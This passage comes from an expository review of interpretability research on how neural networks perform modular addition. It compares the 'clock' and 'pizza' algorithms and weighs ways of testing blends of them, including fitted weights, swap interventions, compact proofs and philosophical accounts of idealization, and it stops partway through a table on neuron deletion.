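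The idea of mixing means more in deeper networks, because a second-layer neuron can receive a wave in a + b directly. McCracken and colleagues needed such waves to describe later layers in transformers, but not to describe MLPs at any depth. In two-layer transformers, separate waves in a and b fitted almost all second-layer neurons under the best training settings, but few settings gave this result. Even where second-layer neurons receive waves in a + b, the first layer may have produced them by the pizza method. To show that the waves' strength no longer follows the pizza's factor, one would have to measure how it varies with a − b at each layer.

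The topological evidence does not supply that measurement. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 100 networks of each kind at each depth from one to three layers, and used Betti numbers to classify the shapes. These count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows:

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Hollows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle or flat ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

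Like the transformers, MLPs that add their inputs had discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers. Transformers with learned attention kept fewer discs in their later layers than those with fixed attention. MLPs that take their inputs side by side went from a torus to a circle.

Betti numbers don't depend on how thick a ring is. A clock's points form a thin circle, while those of a corrected pizza with logits close to a clock's form a thick ring whose hole is about half as wide as the ring. Both have one piece and one loop. The software also tends to miss small holes. Whenever the researchers checked an apparent disc in the logits by hand, it turned out to be a ring with a small hole. An apparent change from disc to circle may therefore only mean that the hole got slightly wider.

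### Whether a shared shape means a shared algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' case for a single algorithm does not depend on the disc alone. They propose that every architecture approximates the same map from the torus to a circle:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃).

The map is the rule for adding two angles, written in coordinates. Any network that places its inputs on circles and adds them correctly has to approximate it, so agreement on the map is little evidence about the method. Clocks and pizzas were always supposed to differ in the intermediate steps, which is where architectures still differ on this view.

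In *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues infer that the circuits are "thus equivalent representations" because they have equivalent topology and geometry. Even if they are right, two networks can hold the same representation and use it differently. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examines a related problem in transformers trained to find a given digit of a number written in a given base. The intermediate quantities of the textbook method could be read from the networks' internal activity, but the study argues that researchers must intervene on these quantities to learn whether a network computes its answer from them. For clocks and pizzas, the corresponding experiment would remove the part of the neurons' inputs that lies outside the disc and check whether model B's logits become like a pizza's.

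Gradient symmetricity, one of the older scores, is a further obstacle because it separates the two attention types fairly well. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that both older scores mainly detect unequal phases, which explains why the two types overlap. In their appendix, they attribute the wide range of scores among learned-attention networks to how far the neurons get from equal phases and how well the learned frequencies work together.

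The reply still leaves a systematic difference between the groups. In their table, the researchers label the gap in gradient symmetricity a "very strong difference", but in the text they call the distance between the attention types small. They also conclude in the appendix that both kinds of transformer are "far from vector addition", although in the main text they group both with the adding MLPs as nearly the same.

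The conflict arises partly because maximum mean discrepancy, as used here, depends heavily on how much two groups overlap. By construction, adding MLPs have a gradient symmetricity of exactly 1, so even transformers that score slightly lower can appear very far from them. The distances show that the groups are distinguishable, but not that they use different algorithms.

Research from 2026 has not settled the dispute. *The Discrete-Log Clock* credits the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem with unifying the known addition algorithms, yet treats the clock and the pizza as separate solutions in the same section. *Grokking Can Be Steered*, from November, still tests its networks for a pizza component. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a transformer that generates images of the answer using a "quadratic mixture" of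 the two inputs' features, which is closer to multiplying than to averaging.

Theoretical work has covered only the two ends of the phase continuum. The networks of He and colleagues have equal phases, while *Probability-Signature Dynamics* covers independent phases. No 2026 study appears to have repeated the phase measurements on trained transformers or challenged them directly.

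## Fitting a blend and testing it against rival descriptions

Calling a network "half clock, half pizza" means little until someone says what the halves multiply. The usual way is to write the blend as a weighted sum. Let A₁(x), A₂(x) and so on be the outputs that the catalog entries would give for an input x. The blend then predicts

w₁ A₁(x) + w₂ A₂(x) + …

The weights can be constants, as in the per-frequency regression, or depend on the input. In the extreme case, one algorithm has a weight of 1 on any given input and the rest have 0, so the network switches between algorithms. Researchers usually require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1 when the outputs are probabilities, but logits don't need this restriction.

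A blend with freely fitted weights fits at least as well as any one of its entries, because setting the other weights to zero recovers that entry. A better fit is therefore weak evidence for the blend. The blend has to beat both a single entry plus noise, which has fewer parameters, and a description from outside the catalog with as many parameters as the blend. The outside description is easy to forget because it isn't in the catalog.

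Standard statistical penalties for extra parameters help little here, because the penalty for one more weight is negligible when fitting more than 200,000 logits, as at p = 59. Fitting the blend to a random half of the logits and predicting the other half is an equally weak test, because both halves come from the same kinds of input. A useful test needs inputs or interventions for which the rival descriptions predict different results.

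### Weights that the data cannot fix

Suppose a network with p = 12 and one frequency, k = 1, has the correct logit (1 − λ) + λ|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|, where λ is the pizza share. When a and b are neighbours on the circle, the clock's correct logit is 1 and the pizza's is 0.97. A researcher has 100 questions with neighbouring inputs, and each correct logit also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows how precisely the researcher can estimate λ, and how that precision changes after replacing a few of the questions with ones whose inputs are opposite each other.

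| Questions | Standard error of λ |
|---|---|
| 100 with neighbouring inputs | 0.29 |
| 98 neighbouring, 2 opposite | 0.07 |
| 90 neighbouring, 10 opposite | 0.03 |

If the true share is 0.5, the first set could easily give an estimate near 0 or near 1. Either estimate would predict the logits for neighbouring inputs to within 0.02, so both would seem to fit equally well. Matching the second row's precision with only neighbouring inputs would take about 1,800 questions.

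More questions of the same kind would not remove systematic errors either. If the network's logits are 3% smaller than the formula assumes, the estimate from the first set moves from 0.5 to about 1.4, while the estimate from the third set moves by only 0.02.

Suppose that the opposite inputs give a correct logit of 0.5. This rules out both a pure clock and a pure pizza. A blend with λ = ½ fits, but so does a network whose neurons have partly correlated phases for a and b, with a standard deviation of 68° in the phase difference. Both descriptions have one free parameter.

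| Inputs | Clock | Pizza | Blend, λ = ½ | Partly correlated phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neighbouring | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| A quarter turn apart | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Opposite | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Although opposite inputs are best for separating a clock from a pizza, they can't separate these two descriptions. Twenty questions with inputs a quarter turn apart would separate them, since the gap of 0.09 is about four standard errors. The informative inputs depend on the descriptions being compared, so a researcher who never writes down the outside description may never test the inputs that would provide evidence for it.

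### Predicting behaviour outside the fit

Researchers have fitted blends to several tasks other than modular addition. Some studied in-context learning, in which a trained model works out a task from its input without changing its weights. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers to continue sequences built from ten possible states. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Training used between 4 and 2,048 chains.

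The catalog's four predictors come from two choices. A predictor can count how often each state occurs or which state follows which. It can then use those counts directly ("inference"), or use them to find the training chains that match best and average their predictions ("retrieval"). At each stage of training, Park and colleagues fitted the blend's four weights to the transformer's predicted probabilities, using only sequences from the training chains. The fit was almost perfect in every setting.

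They then used the same weights to predict how well the transformer would handle chains it had never seen. This is a much harder test than holding out random data, because retrieval, unlike inference, works poorly on new chains. In a network trained on 64 chains, the weights shifted after about 1,000 training steps from inference based on which state follows which to retrieval based on the same information. Retrieval is more accurate on the training chains, but the shift implied that performance on new chains would get worse, and it did.

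Two other tests distinguish the algorithms without any fitting. The first shuffles a sequence, which preserves how often each state occurs but destroys the order, so it harms only the algorithms that use transitions. The second detects retrieval. Park and colleagues gave the transformer a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to a fresh random set. In each region of training conditions, the algorithm these tests identified as dominant was also the one with the largest fitted weight.

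These weights describe only outputs. A transformer could compute the four predictions and average them, or it could compute a single prediction that happens to lie between them. Park and colleagues found preliminary evidence inside the network. They could reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities from its neurons after it had returned to retrieval, but not while it was using inference. This supports retrieval as a real mechanism, but it does not explain what a retrieval weight of 0.4 would correspond to inside the network.

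Fitting new weights at every stage of training also gives a blend a lot of freedom. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, removed most of it by predicting the weights. They studied three tasks: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression, and classification. Each has two predictors, M, which assumes that the current problem is one of those seen in training, and G, which assumes that it comes from the wider distribution behind them. The blend is

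σ(η) M + (1 − σ(η)) G,

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. The quantity η measures how strongly a rational learner would favour M after N training steps:

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

Here ΔL is how much lower M's average error on the training data is than G's. K_M and K_G are the predictors' complexities, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing the code and data that each one needs. M must store every training problem, so it is usually the more complex. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the learner gives G more weight. As N grows, M's lower error can outweigh its complexity.

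The formula has only three free parameters, α, β and γ, and one set of values covers all the saved stages of 11 training runs. Its predictions also held in conditions not used for fitting. Across 72 sets of conditions, they averaged an R² of 0.97 for regression, 0.92 agreement with the transformer's classifications, and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urn task. The formula also predicts that the switch from G to M takes disproportionately longer as the number of training problems grows. This largely held in the transformers, but the last two measured switches departed from the prediction.

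Blending weights are stronger evidence for a blend when a theory predicts them in advance than when they are chosen to fit. They still describe only the networks' outputs, since Wurgaft and colleagues did not use the networks' internal weights. The formula also doesn't cover sequences from new problems or the earliest part of training, when other simple predictors still describe the transformer well. Because it blends only two algorithms, it would need an extension to reproduce the four-way mixtures that Park and colleagues found.

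Undetermined weights are a problem here too. Wurgaft and colleagues place a transformer between M and G by taking its distance from G minus its distance from M, then dividing by the distance between M and G. With enough training problems, M and G make nearly the same predictions. The denominator is then close to zero, so small deviations that neither predictor explains can greatly change the transformer's apparent position.

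### Swapping internal values between inputs

Researchers can test a claim about a network's internal parts by running the network on two inputs, copying part of its internal state from the second run into the first, and seeing how the first run's answer changes. This is called an interchange intervention, or swap. A description that specifies what the copied part represents predicts the new answer.

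Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used swaps to find out how language models retrieve facts from a list such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". Asked what Tim loves, a model could retrieve the answer in three ways:

- **Positional:** it notes that Tim is in the fourth clause and looks up the drink or food there.
- **Lexical:** it looks for whatever is bound to the name "Tim".
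- **Reflexive:** an earlier step has already produced a pointer to the word "tea", and the model follows it.

On ordinary prompts all three give the same answer, so ordinary data can't determine their weights. The second input in the swap separates them by pairing Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea. Its question is about Ann. The researchers copied the model's internal state at the last word of this prompt into the original run, just before the model would retrieve its answer. A positional signal then points to the second clause, which contains jam in the original prompt. A lexical signal points to Ann, who loves ale in that prompt, and a reflexive signal points to pie. If the swap has no effect, the answer is still tea.

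Alternatively, the model may answer "pie" because the copied state already contains the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by changing Ann's food in the second prompt to cod, which is not in the original list. Copying the state at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The earlier layer therefore holds a pointer, which fails if the word it points to is missing.

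The fitted blend gives each of 20 clauses a score. The positional part is a bell curve centred on the indicated clause, with a width that depends on where the clause is in the list. The lexical and reflexive parts each add a single spike, whose height also depends on position. That makes 44 free parameters. The data are 8,000 probability distributions, one for each combination of the three indicated clauses, and the researchers fitted the blend to 70% of them. The table shows how similar the blend is to the distributions from Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter model, where 1 means identical. The columns separate questions that asked for the first, second or third item in a clause.

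| Description | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full blend | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional part | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical part | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive part | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only, the earlier view | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The lexical part contributes almost nothing when the question asks for the first item, and the reflexive part contributes little for the third. The first result makes sense because these models can only look back at earlier words, so the first item cannot store information about later words. A blend may need all three mechanisms overall, but not for every kind of question.

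The weights here correspond only loosely to signals inside the model. The swap copies the entire state at the last word, so it shows that the state carries all three signals but not whether they occupy separate parts of it. Each distribution is also an average over 150 swaps. An even split between jam and ale could mean that the model gave them equal probability in every swap, or that it strongly favored jam in half the swaps and ale in the other half, and the fit cannot distinguish these cases.

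The simple sum also leaves out interactions. The lexical signal is stronger when it points to a clause near the positional one, and weaker when it points to a clause near the reflexive one. Many of the answers that match none of the three mechanisms fall close to the positional clause, which is why replacing the bell curve with a single exact position lowers the similarity to about 0.85. The balance also changes with text length. Adding filler sentences between the clauses weakened the lexical signal, so weights fitted to short lists do not carry over unchanged to long documents.

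In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) treat a blend as switching between algorithms, assigning each input to one instead of averaging several. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and to evaluate short true-or-false expressions. The candidate algorithms for addition included one that adds the first two numbers before the third and another that starts with the last two. For each candidate, they searched each layer for a group of directions that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate result when the values along those directions were swapped between inputs.

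In the middle layers, every informative candidate passed some swaps and failed others. Pîslar and colleagues therefore looked for the largest set of inputs on which each candidate passed at a chosen rate, and assigned the remaining inputs to a trivial model that specifies no intermediate steps. When they required every swap to succeed on the true-or-false task, single candidates covered at most about half of the 64 inputs, while one pair covered 75% and another covered 88%. When they accepted a success rate of 80%, single candidates covered every input, so combining them added nothing.

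These weights describe internal parts, since they record which intermediate result a layer holds for a given input. But the researchers chose the groups using the same swaps they used to score them, so the 88% measures fit, not predictive accuracy. The method also lists the inputs for each candidate but gives no rule for sorting a new one. Failed swaps alone do not prove that the network switches, because a layer that partly represents the sum of the first two numbers on every input could also pass some swaps and fail others.

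Even perfect results may not single out one description. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two incompatible algorithms, and both passed every swap. The algorithms' steps could be matched to the neurons in 159 ways, and choosing the simplest match did not narrow them to one. Networks that learned several logical functions at once were less ambiguous, but some ambiguity remained.

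Much of this ambiguity comes from the freedom to choose where in the network each step takes place. Pîslar and colleagues search for the best directions in a layer, which leaves much more freedom than Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method of copying one whole state and choosing only the layer. Swaps are most convincing when researchers fix the location in advance and each rival description predicts a different answer.

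### How much a description helps to prove

A description can also be judged by how little computation a proof based on it needs to show that the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The simplest proof of accuracy runs a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network.

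A good description makes most of that work unnecessary. These networks attend much more to larger numbers and then copy what they attend to. We can use this pattern in a proof to treat many inputs together, but we must assume the worst about everything the pattern leaves out. An inaccurate description therefore gives a weak guarantee, and a complicated one makes the proof long. Because the test measures both accuracy and simplicity, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for mechanistic explanations in general.

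| What the proof uses | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: checks every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| The network's division into three paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| The attention pattern as well | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the free parameters that would still be needed to specify the network's behaviour. For a blend, this count provides a comparison that a simple fit does not. A few extra weights lengthen the proof only slightly, and they are worth adding if they shrink the unexplained remainder enough to improve the guarantee. A blend that needs a separate weight for every input has no advantage, because its proof has to go through the inputs one by one, as the brute-force proof does.

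Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the test to competing descriptions from earlier work. Their networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. This task is related to modular addition, but it uses the 120 possible rearrangements instead of p numbers. One earlier account explained such networks using cosets, and another using matrices that represent the rearrangements. Wu and colleagues found further structure linking the neurons and proposed an account that includes both earlier observations.

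The researchers trained 100 networks. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed a minimum accuracy of 0% for every network. Proofs based on the new account guaranteed 50.4% on average and took about a third as long as checking every input. The new guarantees were near 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. The researchers found that many of the networks where the proofs failed lacked part of the structure that the new account describes. Among the 55 networks without these departures from the account, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

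Swaps and similar interventions had been less informative. Wu and colleagues repeated an earlier study's interventions on a network in which the coset account could not be correct, and the results still supported the same conclusion as before. Their case is also a reason for caution about blends, because two accounts of the same network can look like two algorithms when each is an incomplete description of one mechanism. Fitting weights to the two accounts would not reveal the missing structure.

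A weak guarantee is not strong evidence against a description, however, because the guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. In the last row of the table above, leaving out one algebraic trick cuts the guarantee from 70.2% to 34.9%, although the description of the network is the same. A guarantee can also be weak because the proof assumes the worst about how small errors combine. Gross and colleagues found that this assumption made the guarantee worthless when they simplified several matrices in turn, even though the actual combined error was small.

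A proof about a clock–pizza blend should limit the error in the logits, as Yip and colleagues did for the pizza's integral, rather than guarantee accuracy. At a single frequency, λ affects the size of the logits but not their order, except when a pure pizza's logits vanish. A proof about accuracy could therefore succeed with a badly wrong value of λ, whereas a limit on the logits' error would be sensitive to the weights.

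## Deciding whether a catalog of algorithms helps or misleads

Every test of a clock–pizza blend relies on the assumption that the clock and pizza algorithms are good reference points. Researchers could agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about this assumption. They might regard the two algorithms as useful idealizations, misdescriptions, coordinates for locating a network, or versions of one more abstract algorithm. Philosophers of science have studied similar disagreements about simplified models in other fields, and their distinctions help turn this disagreement into questions that experiments can answer.

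### Entries as idealizations

*Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), by the philosopher Michael Weisberg, distinguishes three reasons for using a description known to be false. In Galilean idealization, researchers leave out details to make a problem easier to solve, and they expect to restore them later. Minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that make the essential difference. In multiple-models idealization, researchers keep several incompatible models because no single model serves every purpose.

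The pizza algorithm has been used in all these ways. Yip and colleagues used Galilean idealization when they began with the plain pizza formula and later added the secondary frequencies. The plain formula is also a minimalist account of why averaging is enough to add two numbers and where it has difficulty. Using the clock formula to predict a network's logits and the pizza formula to explain the same network's circuit is an example of multiple models.

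Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that researchers often have no reason to remove an idealization, because it can help them grasp a causal pattern that holds across many cases. Which pattern matters depends on what they want to know. On this view, the pizza formula can be useful even though every real network departs from it. A better objection would be that the networks lack the pattern it describes, or that the pattern doesn't help answer the researchers' question.

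The sociologist Max Weber defended a similar practice in a 1904 essay on objectivity in social science. Weber's "ideal type" is a consistent picture made by exaggerating some features of real cases and combining them. No real case matches it exactly, and a historian uses it to see how real cases differ from it. Yip and colleagues found the role of the secondary frequencies in much the same way, by asking why their network's logits departed from the pizza formula.

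A weakness of an ideal type, though, is that mismatches can't refute it, because no network has to match it. Its users therefore have to show that the mismatches teach us something about the networks.

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the general case for looking for named algorithms. They propose a growing library that lists basic operations, the tasks that need each one, and the mechanisms that can carry it out. A named algorithm implies particular intermediate steps, so researchers can test for it by checking whether those steps occur. Eberle and colleagues also argue that nobody interprets data without expectations, which is a reason to state the candidate algorithms openly and test them.

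In their own case study, the researchers gave two versions of the language model Llama 3.1 a description of connected rooms and asked whether a path to a goal was valid. They tested whether the models used breadth-first search, which checks every room one step away before going further, or depth-first search, which follows one route to its end before trying another. At each layer, they treated the two rooms with the most similar internal representations as one step of the search. Neither algorithm matched most of the steps. In the smaller model, on average, 18% matched breadth-first search and 24% matched depth-first search, and the larger model gave similar results.

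The comparison assumed one step per layer, so a search that spread its steps differently across the layers would also have failed it. Still, the candidate algorithms were specific enough for the researchers to reject. The researchers suggest that the model gradually directs its attention along the correct path instead of searching exhaustively. In the smaller model, the last position in the prompt attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 of 32 layers, and more to rooms on the wrong path in only three.

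### Algorithms that would work

A catalog lists algorithms that could solve the task, but a network may not use any of them. In *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006), Carl Craver distinguishes how-possibly models, which describe how something might work, from how-actually models, which describe its real parts and what they do. Researchers may mistake a catalog entry, which is a how-possibly model, for a how-actually model once it has a name and a formula.

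Modular addition has a good example of an algorithm that works and that networks seem not to use. Zhong and colleagues point out that a network could skip the doubling of the midpoint's angle. It could compare the midpoint with a point at half of each candidate's angle and take the absolute value, which gives the logit

|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| |cos(w_k(a+b−c)/2)|.

This is largest at the right answer and needs only an absolute value, but Zhong and colleagues report that it is not common in trained networks. Its narrow margins may be one reason. For 8 + 6 with p = 12 and k = 1, the right answer leads its neighbours by 0.03, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary pizza algorithm.

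Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the clock "theoretically plausible" but deny that training produces it. If they are right, the clock is a how-possibly model of addition in every network they studied, however well its formula fits the logits.

A catalog can also mislead when applied to large language models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reviews evidence that these models place numbers on several circles at once, even for ordinary addition, and represent months on a circle with twelve positions. It also cites a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B used one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and ordinary sums. The model did this even though it had the circle that a clock with p = 12 requires, which would make the clock a natural guess for how it works out which month comes six months after August.

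Whether an account is how-possibly or how-actually also depends on the question. Alisa Bokulich made this point in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes* (2014), about computer models of striped vegetation in some dry regions. A model may give the actual explanation of why stripes form but only a possible explanation of the detailed process. Likewise, "it averages the inputs and doubles the angle" is a well-tested explanation of how fixed-attention networks add. "It multiplies the inputs" is a much less secure explanation for model B, whose first-layer neurons look like a pizza network's.

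### Kinds without sharp edges

The networks in the catalog vary continuously. A pizza's logits move smoothly towards a clock's as a secondary frequency grows or as the neurons' phases spread out. Critics can also object that the catalog nonetheless sorts these networks into kinds, but this is a problem only if real kinds need sharp boundaries, and the philosopher Richard Boyd argued that they don't. *Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa* (1999) describes a natural kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because underlying mechanisms keep them together. Some members lack some of the properties, and borderline cases are normal, as they are between species.

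The pizza algorithm meets this standard well. Symmetric gradients, logits for the correct answer that shrink as the inputs move apart, and failures on nearly opposite inputs tend to occur together. They have a common cause, since the neurons receive little besides the sum of the two embeddings. Secondary frequencies can hide the last two properties, but Boyd's account allows for such exceptions.

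The clock does worse. Its typical properties are asymmetric gradients and correct logits that don't depend on a − b. A network can have both either because it multiplies its inputs or because its neurons' phases for a and b are independent. A corrected pizza can have correct logits that barely depend on a − b without having asymmetric gradients.

Craver, in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009), describes how scientists tend to split a kind when they find several mechanisms behind it and to merge two kinds when they find one mechanism behind both. Splitting would divide the catalog's "clock" entry into at least two. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues want to merge "clock" and "pizza", because they find one family of shapes behind both.

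Craver adds that the mechanisms alone don't settle whether two of them count as the same. They can be the same in outline but different in detail, and people choose the level of detail partly according to their interests. But the choice is not arbitrary. Whatever a researcher hopes to explain, an MLP that takes its inputs side by side has no attention weights to multiply them by.

### Entries as coordinates

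Someone who doubts that the clock and pizza algorithms are real categories can still use them as coordinates for describing a network. The per-frequency weights α_k and β_k then give the network's position, much as latitude and longitude give a location on a map. This works even if no network is a pure clock. It also allows a negative pizza weight, which would make no sense as an amount of the pizza algorithm.

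Coordinates should specify a position precisely and cover the cases that occur. The clock and pizza algorithms do poorly on the first requirement because their formulas have a correlation of 0.90. This corresponds to two axes only 26° apart, so a small change in the logits can move a lot of weight from one algorithm to the other.

One can avoid this by describing how the strength of the wave in a + b changes with the distance between the inputs. With θ = w_k(a−b), the strength at one frequency is proportional to

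1 + c₁ cos θ + c₂ cos 2θ + …

These waves are uncorrelated, so their axes are at right angles. The next table gives c₁ and c₂ for ideal networks of the kinds found so far. The corrected pizza has a secondary wave 0.16 times as large as the primary one. The difference between the partly correlated phases is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 60°.

| Network | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|
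| Clock | 0 | 0 |
| Pizza | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Half clock, half pizza | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Corrected pizza | 0.07 | −0.13 |
| Partly correlated phases | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| Independent phases | 0 | 0 |

Every weighted sum of a clock and a pizza lies on the line c₂ = −c₁/5. The corrected pizza and the network with partly correlated phases lie on opposite sides of this line. A network's distance from the line therefore measures how much of the network the catalog's two coordinates leave out. Researchers can calculate this distance without first deciding what the missing part is.

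The bottom row shows that no set of output coordinates can distinguish a clock from a network with independent phases, which has the same position but doesn't multiply.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues would replace both entries, the clock and the pizza, with the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, which does not specify how a network computes the waves. This template has the advantage of covering MLPs and transformers of several depths. It also led to the correct conclusion that the number of frequencies grows only as the logarithm of p, a prediction that neither entry provides by itself.

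Even this template doesn't fit every network. MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use all of the roughly p/2 available frequencies (29 when p = 59), whereas the template needs about five. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either learned embeddings or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number. They do not know why, and they ask whether the two sorts of network learn something different that everyone has missed. A template that covers both sorts gives little idea of how many frequencies to expect, but if it covers only networks with few frequencies, the catalog needs another entry.

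A more serious objection is that abstraction can remove the differences that predict errors. Models A and B both fit the template, so someone who knows only the template cannot predict that model A, cut down to a single circle, fails at particular values of a − b and model B does not.

For some purposes the difference doesn't matter. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) say that a model has "principled understanding" when it stops relying on memorized facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. The clock and pizza algorithms would both qualify, so the abstract description is enough to answer this question. But Beckmann and Queloz also stress that models use different kinds of mechanism in parallel, and that one should ask which of them handle a given task. Answering that question requires a catalog detailed enough to tell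 the mechanisms apart.

### The clock and modular multiplication

A catalog is useful if an entry made for one task helps explain another. The best example so far is modular multiplication, which means multiplying a and b and keeping the remainder after division by p. Earlier studies found that networks trained on this task seemed to use every frequency, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, from June 2026, traces this impression to the order in which those studies arranged the numbers.

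When p is prime, one can write every number from 1 to p − 1 as a power of a single well-chosen number. With p = 7, the powers of 3 are:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying 4 by 5 means adding their exponents, which are also 4 and 5, to get 9. The exponents repeat every six steps, so 9 is equivalent to 3, and the table entry for 3 is 6. This matches direct multiplication, since 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7. Multiplication modulo p is therefore addition modulo p − 1 with the numbers in a different order.

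The study trained a one-layer transformer at p = 113 and put the numbers in order of their logarithms. Frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 then stood out in the embeddings. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a few dominate, rose from 0.07 to 0.58. Almost 97% of the neurons had more than 85% of their variation at one frequency, compared with none in the usual order. Networks for ten primes gave similar results, with four to seven main frequencies. At p = 113, about 80% of random starts led to the same mechanism.

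This strongly supports looking at new networks with known algorithms in mind. It is weaker support for the clock algorithm in particular, because a pizza algorithm that works on logarithms would also have a few strong frequencies and neurons that each specialise in one of them. The study presents striped patterns of neuron activity as the signature of a clock, but it doesn't report gradient symmetricity, distance irrelevance or a fit of the two formulas to the logits.

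At frequency 56, the distinction between a clock and a pizza even disappears. The logarithms run from 0 to 111, so a wave of frequency 56 takes only the values +1 and −1, according to whether the logarithm is even or odd. For two such values u and v,

u × v = |u + v| − 1.

An absolute value and a constant do exactly what multiplication does.

Frequency 47 could distinguish a clock from a plain pizza. The logarithms of a and 113 − a differ by 56, which puts the two numbers opposite each other on the frequency-47 circle and at the same point on the other three. If the network is a clock, frequency 47 should support the right answer as strongly for a × (113 − a) as for a × a. In a plain pizza, it would give no support to the right answer for the first product. Until someone runs this test, the evidence favours the description "adds logarithms on circles", which is closer to the abstract algorithm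 than to either catalog entry.

### Whether networks form clusters

Naming groups of trained networks is convenient and loses little information if few networks fall between the groups. If the networks are spread evenly, a label discards information about every network near a boundary. A histogram of scores is not enough to tell these cases apart, because a score can produce groups even when the networks don't form any.

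Take networks with one frequency and partly correlated phases, spread evenly from C = 0 (independent phases) to C = 1 (a pizza), where C is again the average cosine of the phase difference. If the unrelated variation in the correct logit is a tenth of the logit's average size, distance irrelevance is about

1/√(1 + 22.2 C²).

The networks then have the following scores.

| Distance irrelevance | Share of networks |
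|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 51% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 12% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 16% |

The histogram has a large group at the pizza end and a small one at the clock end, though the networks themselves don't fall into groups. The groups appear because the formula spreads out values in the middle of the range and bunches them together at the ends.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a smooth histogram can hide two kinds. Two equally common groups that follow bell curves of the same width merge into a single hump if their averages are less than two standard deviations apart.

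Experimenters can also create groups through their choice of architectures, as when a collection contains only MLPs that add their embeddings and MLPs that concatenate them. Zhong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by drawing attention rates evenly between 0 and 1, but they plotted scores, which introduces the distortion just described. A fair test would measure C and the size of the secondary wave at every frequency of every network and look for gaps in those quantities, but nobody appears to have published one.

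### What a label predicts

Fully trained networks all answer correctly, so their labels have no errors to predict until someone damages the networks, adds noise or changes the training. The clock and pizza labels have had mixed success under those conditions. The pizza label correctly predicts which sums model A gets wrong when it has only one circle, but the effects of other changes depend on features that the labels leave out.

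*Grokking Can Be Steered* provides the clearest evidence by comparing two groups of side-by-side MLPs that pass its checks for the same algorithm. Training one group with a standard learning rule concentrated the computation in the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. For the other group, the researchers made the learning signal equally large for every neuron, which spread the computation over the equivalent of 254. They then deleted neurons or retrained the networks on a new task. In the table, deletion tolerance is the average accuracy as the share of deleted neurons rises from 0 to 80%. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

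| Test | 154 neurons | 254 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, random deletion | 0.67 | 0.77 |
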